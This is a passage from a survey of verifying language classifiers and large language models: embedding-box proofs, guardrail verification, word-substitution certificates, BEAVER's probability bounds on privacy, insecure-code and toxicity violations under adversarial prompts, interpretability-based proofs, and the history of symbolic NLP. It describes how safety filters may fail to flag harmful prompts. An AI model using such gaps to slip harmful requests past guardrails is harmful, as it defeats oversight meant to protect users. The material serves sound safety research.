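Before drawing the box, the researchers rotate the data so that the directions in which the variants differ most line up with the axes. Suppose three variants had only two coordinates each, at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). An ordinary box around them would be a square of area 4, including the corner (0, 2), which is far from all three. After a 45-degree rotation, the points lie along one axis and the box shrinks to a line. In 30 dimensions, the convex hull, which is the smallest convex shape around the points, would fit even better than the rotated box, but it takes too much computation to find.

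### Verifiability against generalisability

Casadio and colleagues use three measures:

- **Verifiability** is the percentage of regions for which the verifier finds a proof.
- **Generalisability** is the percentage of a set of new sentences whose embeddings fall inside the regions.
- **Embedding error** is the percentage of regions that contain the embedding of at least one sentence from the wrong class.

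The first two tend to conflict. The table gives results for a classifier trained in the ordinary way, without step 4, and checked with ERAN, a sound but incomplete verifier. The new sentences were 144,500 variants of the robot questions and 11,209 variants of the medical ones. A cube with ε = 0.05 extends 0.05 on either side of a sentence's embedding in every dimension.

| Regions | Robot: verifiability | Robot: generalisability | Medical: verifiability | Medical: generalisability |
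|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large box for the whole class | 0% | 50.9% | 0% | 37.1% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 38.5% | 5.0% | 28.5% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.7% | 1.95% | 97.9% | 0.09% |
| Boxes around variants | 1.8% | 47.7% | 50.1% | 28.7% |

The smallest cubes are easy to verify but nearly useless. On the medical data, the verifier proved almost all of them, but the cubes contained only 10 of the 11,209 new sentences. Making the cubes ten times wider multiplies their volume by 10³⁰, because there are 30 dimensions. The wider cubes contain far more sentences, but the proofs mostly fail.

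Verification works better on the boxes around variants. On the medical data, ERAN proved half of them, although their average volume is about 200 times that of the wider cubes, so the shape of a region matters as well as its size. Marabou, a complete verifier that grew out of Reluplex, raised verifiability to 61.6% on the medical boxes and 11.7% on the robot boxes. Training on the boxes raised these figures to 82.2% and 45.1%, and α,β-CROWN reached 88.4% on the medical boxes. When the variants were simply added to the training data instead, Marabou's medical result fell to 38.2%.

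The generalisability figures in the table count every box, whether or not the verifier proved it, and a sentence in an unproved box has no guarantee. A later experiment, which used Vicuna to write more varied paraphrases, counted only sentences in verified boxes. With the best classifier for each dataset, Marabou proved 73.5% of the medical boxes, and these contained 70.6% of the variants. For the robot questions, it proved 21.9% of the boxes, which contained 21.7% of the variants. The close match suggests that each box mostly contains variants of its own sentence. The test sentences came from the same kinds of generator as the sentences used to build the boxes, so it's unclear how many questions from real users would fall inside them.

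### Wrong sentences in a verified box

A proof guarantees that the classifier gives every point in a box the same label, but not that the label is correct for every sentence in the box. Asked to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which does not ask whether the listener is a robot. If the box includes this sentence, the verifier may prove that the classifier mislabels it.

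How bad this is depends on what the classifier is for. If the verified class is "dangerous", the filter blocks some harmless messages. If it is "safe", the filter can let through dangerous messages that the proof guarantees it will classify as safe.

The measured embedding error was small. At most 3 of the 3,400 robot boxes (0.09%) contained a sentence from the wrong class, and none of the medical boxes did. One of these misplaced sentences was "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?".

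But the measure only detects variants of sentences that the dataset had already labelled negative. It misses bad paraphrases of positive sentences, which are inside the box by construction and may be common. When two annotators checked 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings from the robot dataset, one judged the label wrong for 20% of them and the other for 24%. The annotators often disagreed about which labels were wrong, so even people don't agree on where the class ends. Some medical paraphrases were odd, such as "Baldness is upon thee!" for "Hair loss!"

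Discarding variants whose embeddings were too far from the original's raised verifiability on the robot boxes from 15.9% to 21.9%. However, this filter relies on the same embedding function whose ability to represent meaning is in doubt.

### How large the verified networks are

In 2024 the group turned its method into safeNLP, the first language benchmark at VNN-COMP. Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition used two safeNLP networks, one per dataset, each with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. VGG-16 has over 30,000 times as many parameters. Each safeNLP network has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU units. The benchmark consists of 1,080 boxes, with 20 seconds allowed for each. Ladner and colleagues describe the same set-up for 2026.

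The proof doesn't cover the embedding model, which is much larger than the classifier. The version of Sentence-BERT that Casadio and colleagues used has 22 million parameters. If the embedding model places a question about being a robot far from every box, the proof about the classifier is still valid but doesn't apply to that question.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) applies a similar idea to guardrail classifiers, which screen prompts for harmful requests. These classifiers are built on larger models (BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B). The verification starts from the model's internal representation of the whole prompt and covers only the last step of the classification. The paper draws boxes around the representations of known harmful prompts and checks whether the classifier would flag every point inside. For all three models, some points would not be flagged, both with a single large box and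 with several smaller ones.

The paper concludes that none of the classifiers offers a strict guarantee over the region of harmful prompts. The embedding gap affects counterexamples too, because there may be no prompt that produces a vector the classifier fails to flag. The result therefore rules out a proof for these boxes, but it does not show that anyone could get a harmful request past the guardrail.

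### Certifying word substitutions

Another approach is to write the specification in terms of words. For each word w, someone fixes a list S(w) of allowed substitutes. The property is that the label stays the same for every sentence in the set

$$S_{\text{adv}}(x) = \{\, w_1' \dots w_N' \;:\; w_i' \in S(w_i) \cup \{w_i\} \,\}$$

where x is the original sentence w₁…w_N. The set is finite and consists entirely of strings of words. It is still too big to test. With eight substitutes for each word, a 20-word sentence has 9²⁰ versions, or about 12 billion billion.

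Jia et al. and Huang et al. found a way around this in 2019. They enclosed the embeddings of each word's substitutes in a region and used interval arithmetic to bound the network's possible outputs. The regions also contain many points that are not words. These points can make the bounds too loose to prove anything, but they can't make a proof unsound, because the regions cover every allowed sentence. The networks had around 100,000 parameters and did tasks such as classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

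The proof's relevance to meaning depends on which words are listed as substitutes. Jia and colleagues found that replacing "good" with "best" can change whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers often build the lists automatically from words with nearby embeddings, which can include opposites such as "hot" and "cold" because they occur in similar contexts.

Recent work has tried to train networks that are less sensitive to substitutions. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) limits how steeply the output can change as the input changes. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limit the curvature. If a substitution changes input j by δ_j, their bound on the change in output i is

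$$|F_i(x') - F_i(x)| \;\le\; \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

Here M limits the slopes everywhere in the region, and T limits the curvature. The first sum is therefore a valid bound on its own, and adding the second can only loosen it. Any benefit from T must come from its effect on training.

That effect seems to be large. On a task of sorting questions from Yahoo! Answers into ten topics, an ordinary network's accuracy fell to 4.9% when an attack program searched for harmful substitutions, while the new network scored 90.7%. Bouri and colleagues call this "certified robust accuracy", but it is a test result that measures how often one attack program failed on 1,000 questions the network had originally classified correctly. A better attack might succeed more often. The new network was less accurate than the ordinary one on unaltered questions,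 at 63.3% against 72.6%.

For much larger models, researchers use randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a sentence and takes the most common answer. If the majority is big enough, a statistical argument shows that a limited number of substitutions would not change that answer. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on models far too large for a verifier. *CluCERT* (2025) applied the method to ChatGPT-3.5, with 1,000 altered copies of each input. The guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and it applies to the majority vote rather than to a single answer from the model.

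Word-substitution certificates cover only sentences made by swapping listed words into the original. "Are you a robot?" and "Is there a person on the other end?" have different structures, so no list of synonyms connects them. A box in embedding space could contain both, and a proof about the box would then cover them, along with every other sentence whose embedding falls inside. But nobody can list those sentences. A developer has to think of a particular question before checking whether it is in a verified box, and at that point could simply run the classifier on it.

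## What can be proved about a large language model

A classifier like those in the previous section always gives the same input the same label, so a verifier can look for an input that gets the wrong one. A language model samples each token from a probability distribution, so it may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. Nearly every string of tokens has some small probability of appearing, including bad replies, so the claim that a model never gives a bad reply is usually false. A useful claim has to state how probable a bad reply is.

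Proving such a claim requires an oracle, a fixed, decidable test that labels a reply as satisfying or violating a rule. The oracle serves as the specification. It can be a search for forbidden words, or another neural network with a cut-off score. For a single prompt, the probability that the model complies with the rule is a sum over complete replies:

$$P = \sum_{s \text{ satisfies the rule}} P(s \mid \text{prompt})$$

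Each term is the probability of one reply, which is easy to compute by multiplying its token probabilities. But the sum has far too many terms to compute in full, so researchers bound or estimate it.

### What sampling can show

The simplest method is to generate n replies and count the violations. If there are x of them, the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, gives a range for the true probability p of a violation. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to language models. For a confidence of 1 − α, the lower limit p_L and the upper limit p_U solve

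$$\sum_{k=x}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p_L^{\,k} (1-p_L)^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x} \binom{n}{k} p_U^{\,k} (1-p_U)^{n-k} = \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

The first sum is the chance of seeing x or more violations if p were as low as p_L. The second is the chance of seeing x or fewer if p were as high as p_U.

If none of 1,000 replies violates the rule, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.025^(1/1000), or about 0.37%. The lower limit is 0, because "zero or more violations" is certain whatever p is, so the first equation has no solution. A model that violates the rule once in ten million replies would almost certainly produce 1,000 clean replies, just like a model that never violates it. With a single violation, the interval would be 0.0025% to 0.56%.

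Showing that violations are very rare takes many samples. Bringing the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the violation rate down to one in a million takes about 3.7 million replies without a violation. Even then the guarantee is statistical, since up to 5% of such intervals miss the true rate.

### How BEAVER bounds the probability

Sampling uses only the replies, but anyone who has the model's weights can also calculate the probability of every token. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to compute bounds that are certain for a given prompt and oracle.

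BEAVER builds a tree of possible replies. It starts with the empty reply, which has probability 1, and repeatedly picks the most probable reply it has not yet processed. If that reply is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to get the probability of each possible next token, then splits the reply's probability among its continuations. If the reply is finished, the oracle labels it. The lower bound on P is the total probability of the finished replies that satisfy the rule, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that violate it.

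Suppose a user asks for a colleague's contact details, and the oracle rejects any reply that contains an email address. The model's first token is "Sorry" with probability 0.75 and an address (treated as one token) with probability 0.25. The reply ends after "Sorry" with probability 0.8 and always ends after the address.

| Step | Reply | Probability | Action | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
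| 1 | Empty | 1.00 | Extend to "Sorry" (0.75) and the address (0.25) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | "Sorry" | 0.75 | Extend: ends (0.60) or continues (0.15) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | "Sorry", finished | 0.60 | Oracle: satisfies | 0.60 | 1 |
| 4 | Address | 0.25 | Extend: ends (0.25) | 0.60 | 1 |
| 5 | Address, finished | 0.25 | Oracle: violates | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Satisfying replies now account for 0.60 of the probability, violating replies for 0.25, and unexplored replies that start with "Sorry" and continue for 0.15. Some of the unexplored replies may give the address, so P is between 0.60, if all of them do, and 0.75, if none does. The bounds were also correct after every earlier step, so a user can stop at any time.

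A real model may have 150,000 possible tokens at each step. BEAVER keeps only the most probable ones and adds the probability of the rest to the upper bound, as if they all led to replies that satisfy the constraint. This makes the bounds looser but keeps them sound.

The user also sets a tolerance ε, and BEAVER stops once every reply it has left to extend has a probability of at most ε. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can reach a given tolerance with fewer runs of the model. A continuation is never more probable than the reply it extends, so BEAVER extends exactly the replies above ε, and any other method would have to extend those too. The gap between the bounds can still be large when ε is small, because thousands of replies below ε can add up to a large share of the probability.

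### Results on five models

The latest version of the paper, from late 2026, tests five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks:

- **Privacy.** The model sees five names with email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a bankrupt company's emails, and has to supply a sixth person's address. A reply violates the rule if it contains any of 3,294 addresses from the corpus.
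- **Insecure code.** The model continues a C or C++ program that breaks off just before an insecure line. A reply violates the rule if it matches one of 64 patterns for insecure code.
- **Toxicity.** The model finishes a sentence. A reply violates the rule if a classifier called Detoxify gives it, or any opening part of it, a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

Each task has 300 prompts, all with added instructions that press the model to break the rule. Replies are limited to 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the others. A prompt counts as risky if the bounds prove that the probability of compliance is below 0.9, safe if they prove that it is at least 0.9, and open otherwise.

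| Model | Privacy: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open | Toxicity: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

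BEAVER computes sound bounds for models roughly 30 to 500 times as large as VGG-16, the biggest network in the verification competition. It can do this because it runs the model as it is, without bounding the operations inside it. Computing the bounds took about two minutes per prompt on the code and toxicity tasks and a few seconds on privacy.

Many prompts remain open, including 46% of those for code. On toxicity, the lower and upper bounds for Qwen3-4B averaged 0.684 and 0.908 at a tolerance of 0.001. For the same model on code, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduced the number of open prompts from 176 to 99 but took 28 times as many runs of the model.

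BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on toxicity as a sampling method with the same budget, and 1.2 times as many on code. On privacy the two methods agreed almost completely, but sampling needed 13 times as many runs. The comparison puts sampling at a disadvantage because it also had to give bounds that hold with certainty, which it did by adding up the probabilities of the distinct replies it drew. If 95% confidence is enough, sampling could often settle a prompt faster. If five sampled replies all violate the rule, the Clopper–Pearson interval already puts the probability of compliance below 53%, and five replies take at most 160 runs of the model. BEAVER averaged about 540 runs per toxicity prompt, although it did not stop as soon as a prompt was settled.

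### Bounding harm from below

Nazeri and colleagues (July 2026) also search the tree of replies, but for harmful ones. They average the model's internal activations over 64 harmful replies and subtract the average over 64 harmless ones, which gives a direction associated with harm. The search then favours replies that are probable and whose activations point in that direction.

The method adds up the probabilities of replies that the oracle has labelled harmful, so the total can never exceed the true probability of harm. If this direction is poor, the bound is lower but still sound.

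The researchers tested Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B with a budget of 1,000 tokens per setting. Ordinary sampling found no harmful reply in any of the 40 settings they list, so the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the probability of one was always 0. The new method gave a positive lower bound in 38 of the 40, from about 10⁻³⁴ to 10⁻⁶.

A lower bound on the probability of harm can prove that a prompt is dangerous, but it cannot prove that the prompt is safe. A bound of 10⁻³⁴ has no practical use, since a reply that improbable will never appear. Larger bounds are more informative but still leave a wide range. In one setting, the probability of harm is at least 0.0000013 and, based on sampling, probably no more than 10%.

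Wadhwa and colleagues compared their own implementation of this method with BEAVER on 50 prompts for each of two tasks and two models. Their implementation certified 51 of the 200 cases as risky, and BEAVER certified 92. But a case counted as risky only if the probability of a violation was above 10%, whereas Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for rare harm. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would not normally examine a particular reply with a probability of one in a million.

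Neither method can prove that harm is very rare. BEAVER's "safe" label allows up to one reply in ten to violate the rule. To prove a limit of one in a million, BEAVER would have to settle all but a millionth of the probability. Even on the privacy task, which had the shortest replies, the smallest average unsettled probability for any model was 0.004.

### What the bounds cover

Each of BEAVER's bounds applies to one prompt and one set of weights, and assumes that the software picks tokens with exactly the probabilities the model gives. Constrained decoding, for example, changes those probabilities by blocking tokens that would break a rule, so the bound no longer applies. Computing the bound also requires the probability of every token, so outsiders can't verify a model they can reach only through a company's interface.

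The length limit is a serious restriction. If every token in a reply has a probability of 0.9, a 32-token reply has a probability of about 3%, but a 500-token reply has a probability of about 10⁻²³. No single long reply accounts for a useful share of the total probability, and there are too many to examine one by one. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that the number of replies grows in this way and leave longer ones to future work.

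Extending the result to many prompts again requires statistics. The researchers drew 300 prompts for each task at random from a pool of 4,096 to 10,000, counted how many BEAVER certified as risky, and computed a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of such prompts in the pool. For Llama-3.3-70B on code, BEAVER certified 155 of the 300 as risky, so with 95% confidence it would certify between 46% and 57% of the pool as risky. The true share of risky prompts may be higher, because some of the open ones may be risky too. The paper's introduction gives a lower limit of 42% for every model on every task, but its detailed results support that figure only for privacy. The lowest limit in those results is 14%, for Qwen3-4B on toxicity. These figures don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers built the pools from adversarial instructions.

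All the bounds are also relative to the oracle. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so every evaluation, including a benchmark, has to fix a test that a computer can decide. A polite reply full of dangerous advice could easily get a low score from Detoxify, and BEAVER would then count it as satisfying the rule. The specification gap therefore recurs between the oracle and what people mean by a harmful reply.

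One of the BEAVER paper's own experiments shows how an oracle can mislead. The researchers checked the code in both the reasoning and the answers of two models that write out their reasoning before answering. For one model, code in 164 samples of reasoning passed the oracle, but BEAVER certified the answer that followed as risky in 80 of them. In the cases the researchers inspected, the code in the reasoning passed because it stopped before the insecure line, which the model then wrote in its answer.

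### Proofs based on how a network works

BEAVER uses only a model's outputs, so it has to examine replies one at a time. Someone who understood how the weights produce those outputs might be able to cover many cases with one argument. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained network has learned. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of understanding can shorten proofs.

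Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer with a single attention head. On average, the transformers are right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. The theorem to prove is that a given transformer's accuracy over all inputs is at least some number b.

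In these networks, a number's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number, so softmax gives 41 about 3.4 times as much weight as 40. The head then copies whatever it attends to, which is mostly the largest number.

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies, which use this understanding to different degrees. Three of them show the trade-off between the length of a proof, measured here by the computation it takes, and the tightness of its bound:

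| Proof | Average bound on accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2 million |

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input and needs no understanding at all.

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Because of this, the network must be right on the input 5, 17, 40, 12 if it is right on simpler inputs such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 17, 17, 40, 12, which contain only the largest number, the last number and one other. The proof therefore has to check only combinations of three numbers, whose count grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

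The sub-cubic proofs depend on the full account of how the network works. They consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the third. Bounding two parts of the network separately can let the same number take different values in each. The same error made the interval bound too loose in the worked example with two ReLU units. The researchers reduced this error by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other. Without that step, the bound falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

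A mistaken explanation loosens the bound but cannot make such a proof invalid, because the proof assumes the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Researchers can therefore grade explanations by how tight the bound is, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for that purpose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, still lists as an open question how much confidence an explanation deserves when several fit the same behaviour.

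### The problem of unexplained noise

The main obstacle is the part of the network that nobody can explain. Gross and colleagues replaced several of the network's weight matrices with simpler approximations, each with only a small error. The errors mostly cancelled out, but the proof had to allow for the worst way they could combine. Its bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the bound on accuracy became useless.

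If 10,000 independent errors are each either +0.01 or −0.01, their total is typically about 1 in size, but in the worst case it is 100. A proof has to use 100 unless somebody can show that the errors partly cancel. In a deep network, such errors can also grow from layer to layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they don't grow.

The networks had no feed-forward layers or normalisation, both of which language models use. The specification was also unusually easy to write, since the task was to find the largest of four numbers.

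### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had funded the work on compact proofs, concludes in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that provable guarantees for large networks are "unworkable as a long-term goal". ARC objects that a proof has to rule out every hidden pattern that might make the errors correlate, and it is very hard to prove that no such pattern exists. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0 because they see no reason for any other share, but proving it is much harder.

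ARC proposes heuristic explanations, which assume there is no pattern until somebody points one out. They give a best estimate instead of a bound, and the estimate can change when someone finds new structure. For the example of the 10,000 errors, a heuristic explanation would estimate the total at around 1. ARC's estimates for the networks that find the largest number were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

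ARC measures the quality of an explanation in bits of surprise. Its example is a logic circuit with eight inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total surprise is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and reduces the total to about 107. A full explanation is that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other, so one of the two is always true. Describing this takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise. Here the best explanation is also a proof, but ARC doesn't require that in general.

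In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted the more concrete goal of predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling can, as its *Competing with sampling* explains. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, describes a move from experiments on language models to theory about simpler networks with random weights.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a network's average output over random inputs without running any inputs through it. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of layers like those in the ReLU examples. For a single ReLU unit whose input follows a standard bell curve, a formula gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, with no sampling. The method extends this to whole networks by carrying a summary of the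 distribution from layer to layer, starting with averages and correlations and adding corrections for departures from a bell curve.

For networks 256 units wide, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated to within 30% the probability of events that occur roughly once in 570,000 inputs. That many samples would usually include no such event.

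A theorem bounds the method's average error across random networks, but it doesn't guarantee the estimate for any particular network. The theorem also assumes random weights, and trained weights are far from random. Wu and colleagues list trained networks, very deep networks and inputs from real data as open problems.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since launched a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve its methods for random networks, according to its site. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back as executive director in 2026, gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of neural networks exist, but sees less than a 50% chance that finding them is tractable. If the approach fails, he thinks this could well become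 clear within 6 to 12 months.

Even if verification succeeded, people would still need to write the specification. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small. The plan includes a mathematically well-defined function that scores the model's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, by how good they are. ARC allows this function to be slow and impractical, but somebody still has to define "good" in formal terms.

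## How symbolic programs handled ordinary language

Early researchers hoped to process ordinary language with hand-written rules, and for about fifteen years nearly all of them worked on translation. In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer in New York that translated Russian sentences into English. The program had 250 words and six grammar rules, as Hutchins recounts in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*. The demonstration raised hopes of high-quality automatic translation in the near future.

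According to Winograd's *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (1974), researchers at first thought a program could translate by looking up each word in a dictionary, then reordering the results to fit the grammar of the other language. Winograd illustrates the problem with "The fish was bought by the cook" and "The fish was bought by the river", which have the same grammar but need different constructions in Japanese. A translator chooses correctly because they know that rivers don't buy things.

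### "The box was in the pen"

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel turned this kind of difficulty into an argument against the whole project. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), a boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." A symbolic program would process that sentence in three stages:

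1. **Dictionary.** "Pen" has two entries, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. (It has others, but Bar-Hillel assumes just these two.)
2. **Parse.** "The box" is the subject, "was" is the verb and "in the pen" is a phrase of place. The parse is the same for both senses of "pen", so it rules out neither.
3. **Choice of sense.** The program can use a special glossary for the subject of the text, or it can look at the neighbouring words.

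Neighbouring words often help a program choose between a word's meanings, but they can mislead it. A program that has linked "inkstand" with writing will translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly, but it will also choose the writing sense of "pen" in "The inkstand was in the pen", where the word means an enclosure. Similarly, the more reliably a chemistry glossary gives a word's usual meaning in that field, the less likely anyone is to notice the rare case where the word means something else.

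Human readers use what they know about sizes. Written out as rules, that knowledge might look like this:

- If one thing is in another, it is the smaller of the two.
- A toy box is bigger than a writing pen.
- A toy box is smaller than a playpen.

If "pen" means a writing tool, the first rule makes the box smaller than the pen and the second makes it bigger, which is a contradiction. The playpen sense causes no conflict, so the program should choose it.

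Anyone could add these three rules to a program, but the next sentence would need different ones. The rules also have exceptions. An umbrella can be in a bag shorter than itself, and a flaw in a pen has no size to compare. Bar-Hillel points out that the story might be a fairy tale or a dream.

Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually replied that someone should give the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this would require a "universal encyclopedia" and called the idea "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People work such facts out when they need them. Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them when a person would.

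Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by how much ambiguity a program had removed. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. A program that settles all but four of the words, and leaves three options for each of those, reduces the total to 3⁴, or 81. Although this removes most of the ambiguity, he expected the rest to take many times the effort already spent. He recommended that a human editor correct the machine's output. Two years later, he counted himself among a growing minority who were nearly certain that unaided machines would never approach the quality of qualified human translators (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

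### The ALPAC report

By 1964 the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had been funding machine translation research for about a decade and wanted advice on it. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reported in *Language and Machines* (1966) that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text without human editing, and that there was no immediate prospect of it. In 1962, after eight years of work, Georgetown's project had tried to produce useful output but needed people to correct it. The corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones.

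The committee printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One system translated a phrase as "cells of different tissues" and another as "cages of different fabrics", because Russian uses one word for cells and cages and another for tissues and fabrics. A third system gave both meanings and left the reader to choose, so its list of plants included "onion/bow". The fourth translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". These samples were harder to read than the output of the 1954 demonstration, which had used simple or specially selected sentences.

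People could still get information from raw machine translations. In a test with physics documents, their readers were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editing reduced these gaps to 3%, 11% and 13%, but editing also removed any saving. The US Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33. A government service that used freelance translators charged $16 per 1,000 English words, and the committee's reviewers preferred its work.

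ALPAC put government spending on machine translation and related work at about $20 million over ten years. It found no shortage of human translators. It recommended continued support for computational linguistics as a science, along with practical aids for translators. The West German armed forces already used one such aid, a computer that printed a glossary of the technical terms in each document. In a small trial, translators without the glossary took 66% longer on average than those with it, who made a third fewer errors.

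Few American projects remained when *Science* covered the report. Nelson (1967) names those at the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA.

### SHRDLU and the world of blocks

One way to give a program the knowledge of the world it needs to understand a sentence is to choose a world small enough to describe completely. Terry Winograd did this at MIT with SHRDLU, which he presented in a 1972 book. SHRDLU controlled a simulated robot arm above a table with a box and some coloured blocks and pyramids. Users typed commands, questions and statements in English. SHRDLU could answer how many blocks were not in the box, or whether the arm had touched any pyramid before it put the green one on the little cube.

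Winograd treated every sentence as a program for the listener to run. Take the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid". The parser identifies it as a description of an object, with a noun, an adjective and a clause. The dictionary defines a cube as a block whose dimensions are all equal. From these, SHRDLU builds a search procedure in a programming language called PLANNER:

1. Find a block and call it X.
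2. Check that X is red.
3. Check that the sides of X are equal.
4. Find a pyramid and call it Y.
5. Check that X supports Y.

Suppose the first block PLANNER finds is a red cube with nothing on top. Steps 1 to 4 succeed and step 5 fails, so PLANNER returns to the most recent choice and tries another pyramid. When it runs out of pyramids, it goes back to step 1 and tries another block. The search ends when some pair passes every step or when no pairs remain.

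The same procedure serves several purposes. For the command "pick up a red cube which supports a pyramid", SHRDLU runs the search and then grasps the block it finds. If asked whether such a cube exists, it reports whether the search succeeded. A user can also define a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, then have SHRDLU build one.

Commands set off further procedures. To grasp a block while holding another, SHRDLU first had to put down the one in its hand, which meant finding space for it on the table. It recorded which goal each action served. When a user asked why it had picked something up, it gave the goal one level higher. If the user kept asking why, it eventually answered that the user had asked it to.

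SHRDLU also resolved some ambiguities by consulting facts about the world, which Bar-Hillel had thought machines could not do. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean putting a blue pyramid that is already on a block into the box, or putting the blue pyramid on a block that is already in the box. SHRDLU tried the first reading, searched its database for a blue pyramid on a block, found none and tried the second. This worked because the database held the position of every object in SHRDLU's world.

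That completeness is hard to reproduce elsewhere. Winograd thought that a program translating a newspaper would need all the varied knowledge that a reader brings to it. The dictionary would also be hard to extend, because many definitions were programs with special cases. For example, "pick up the big red block" means grasp it and lift it, but "pick up all of your toys" means put them away. "The" can refer to something already mentioned, the only thing of its kind, or a whole species, as in "the albatross is a strange bird".

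Even a complete set of facts about objects would not have been enough. Winograd gives the example "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." Here "it" is the table if the speaker has just asked for the toolbox, and the bottle if they have just asked for the furniture polish. To work this out, a listener has to know what tools and polish are for and consider why the speaker is mentioning the accident. SHRDLU could infer a speaker's purpose only in a primitive way, for instance by assuming that people don't ask questions they could answer from what they have just said. It did not handle hypothetical statements.

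### Montague's fragments of English

The logician Richard Montague wanted a mathematical theory of how the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts, and he did not build a program. In papers from 1970 to 1973, he argued that there is no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the formal languages of logic. To support this, he defined fragments of English as precisely as logicians define formal languages.

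In Montague's method, each word has a grammatical category and a translation into logic, and every rule for combining phrases comes with a rule for combining their translations. Leaving out the parts that deal with times and possible worlds, "every" becomes

$$\lambda P\, \lambda Q\; \forall x\, (P(x) \Rightarrow Q(x))$$

The symbols λP and λQ mark two blanks to be filled with properties. Putting "Swede" in the first blank gives the meaning of "every Swede", and putting "sleeps" in the second gives the meaning of the whole sentence:

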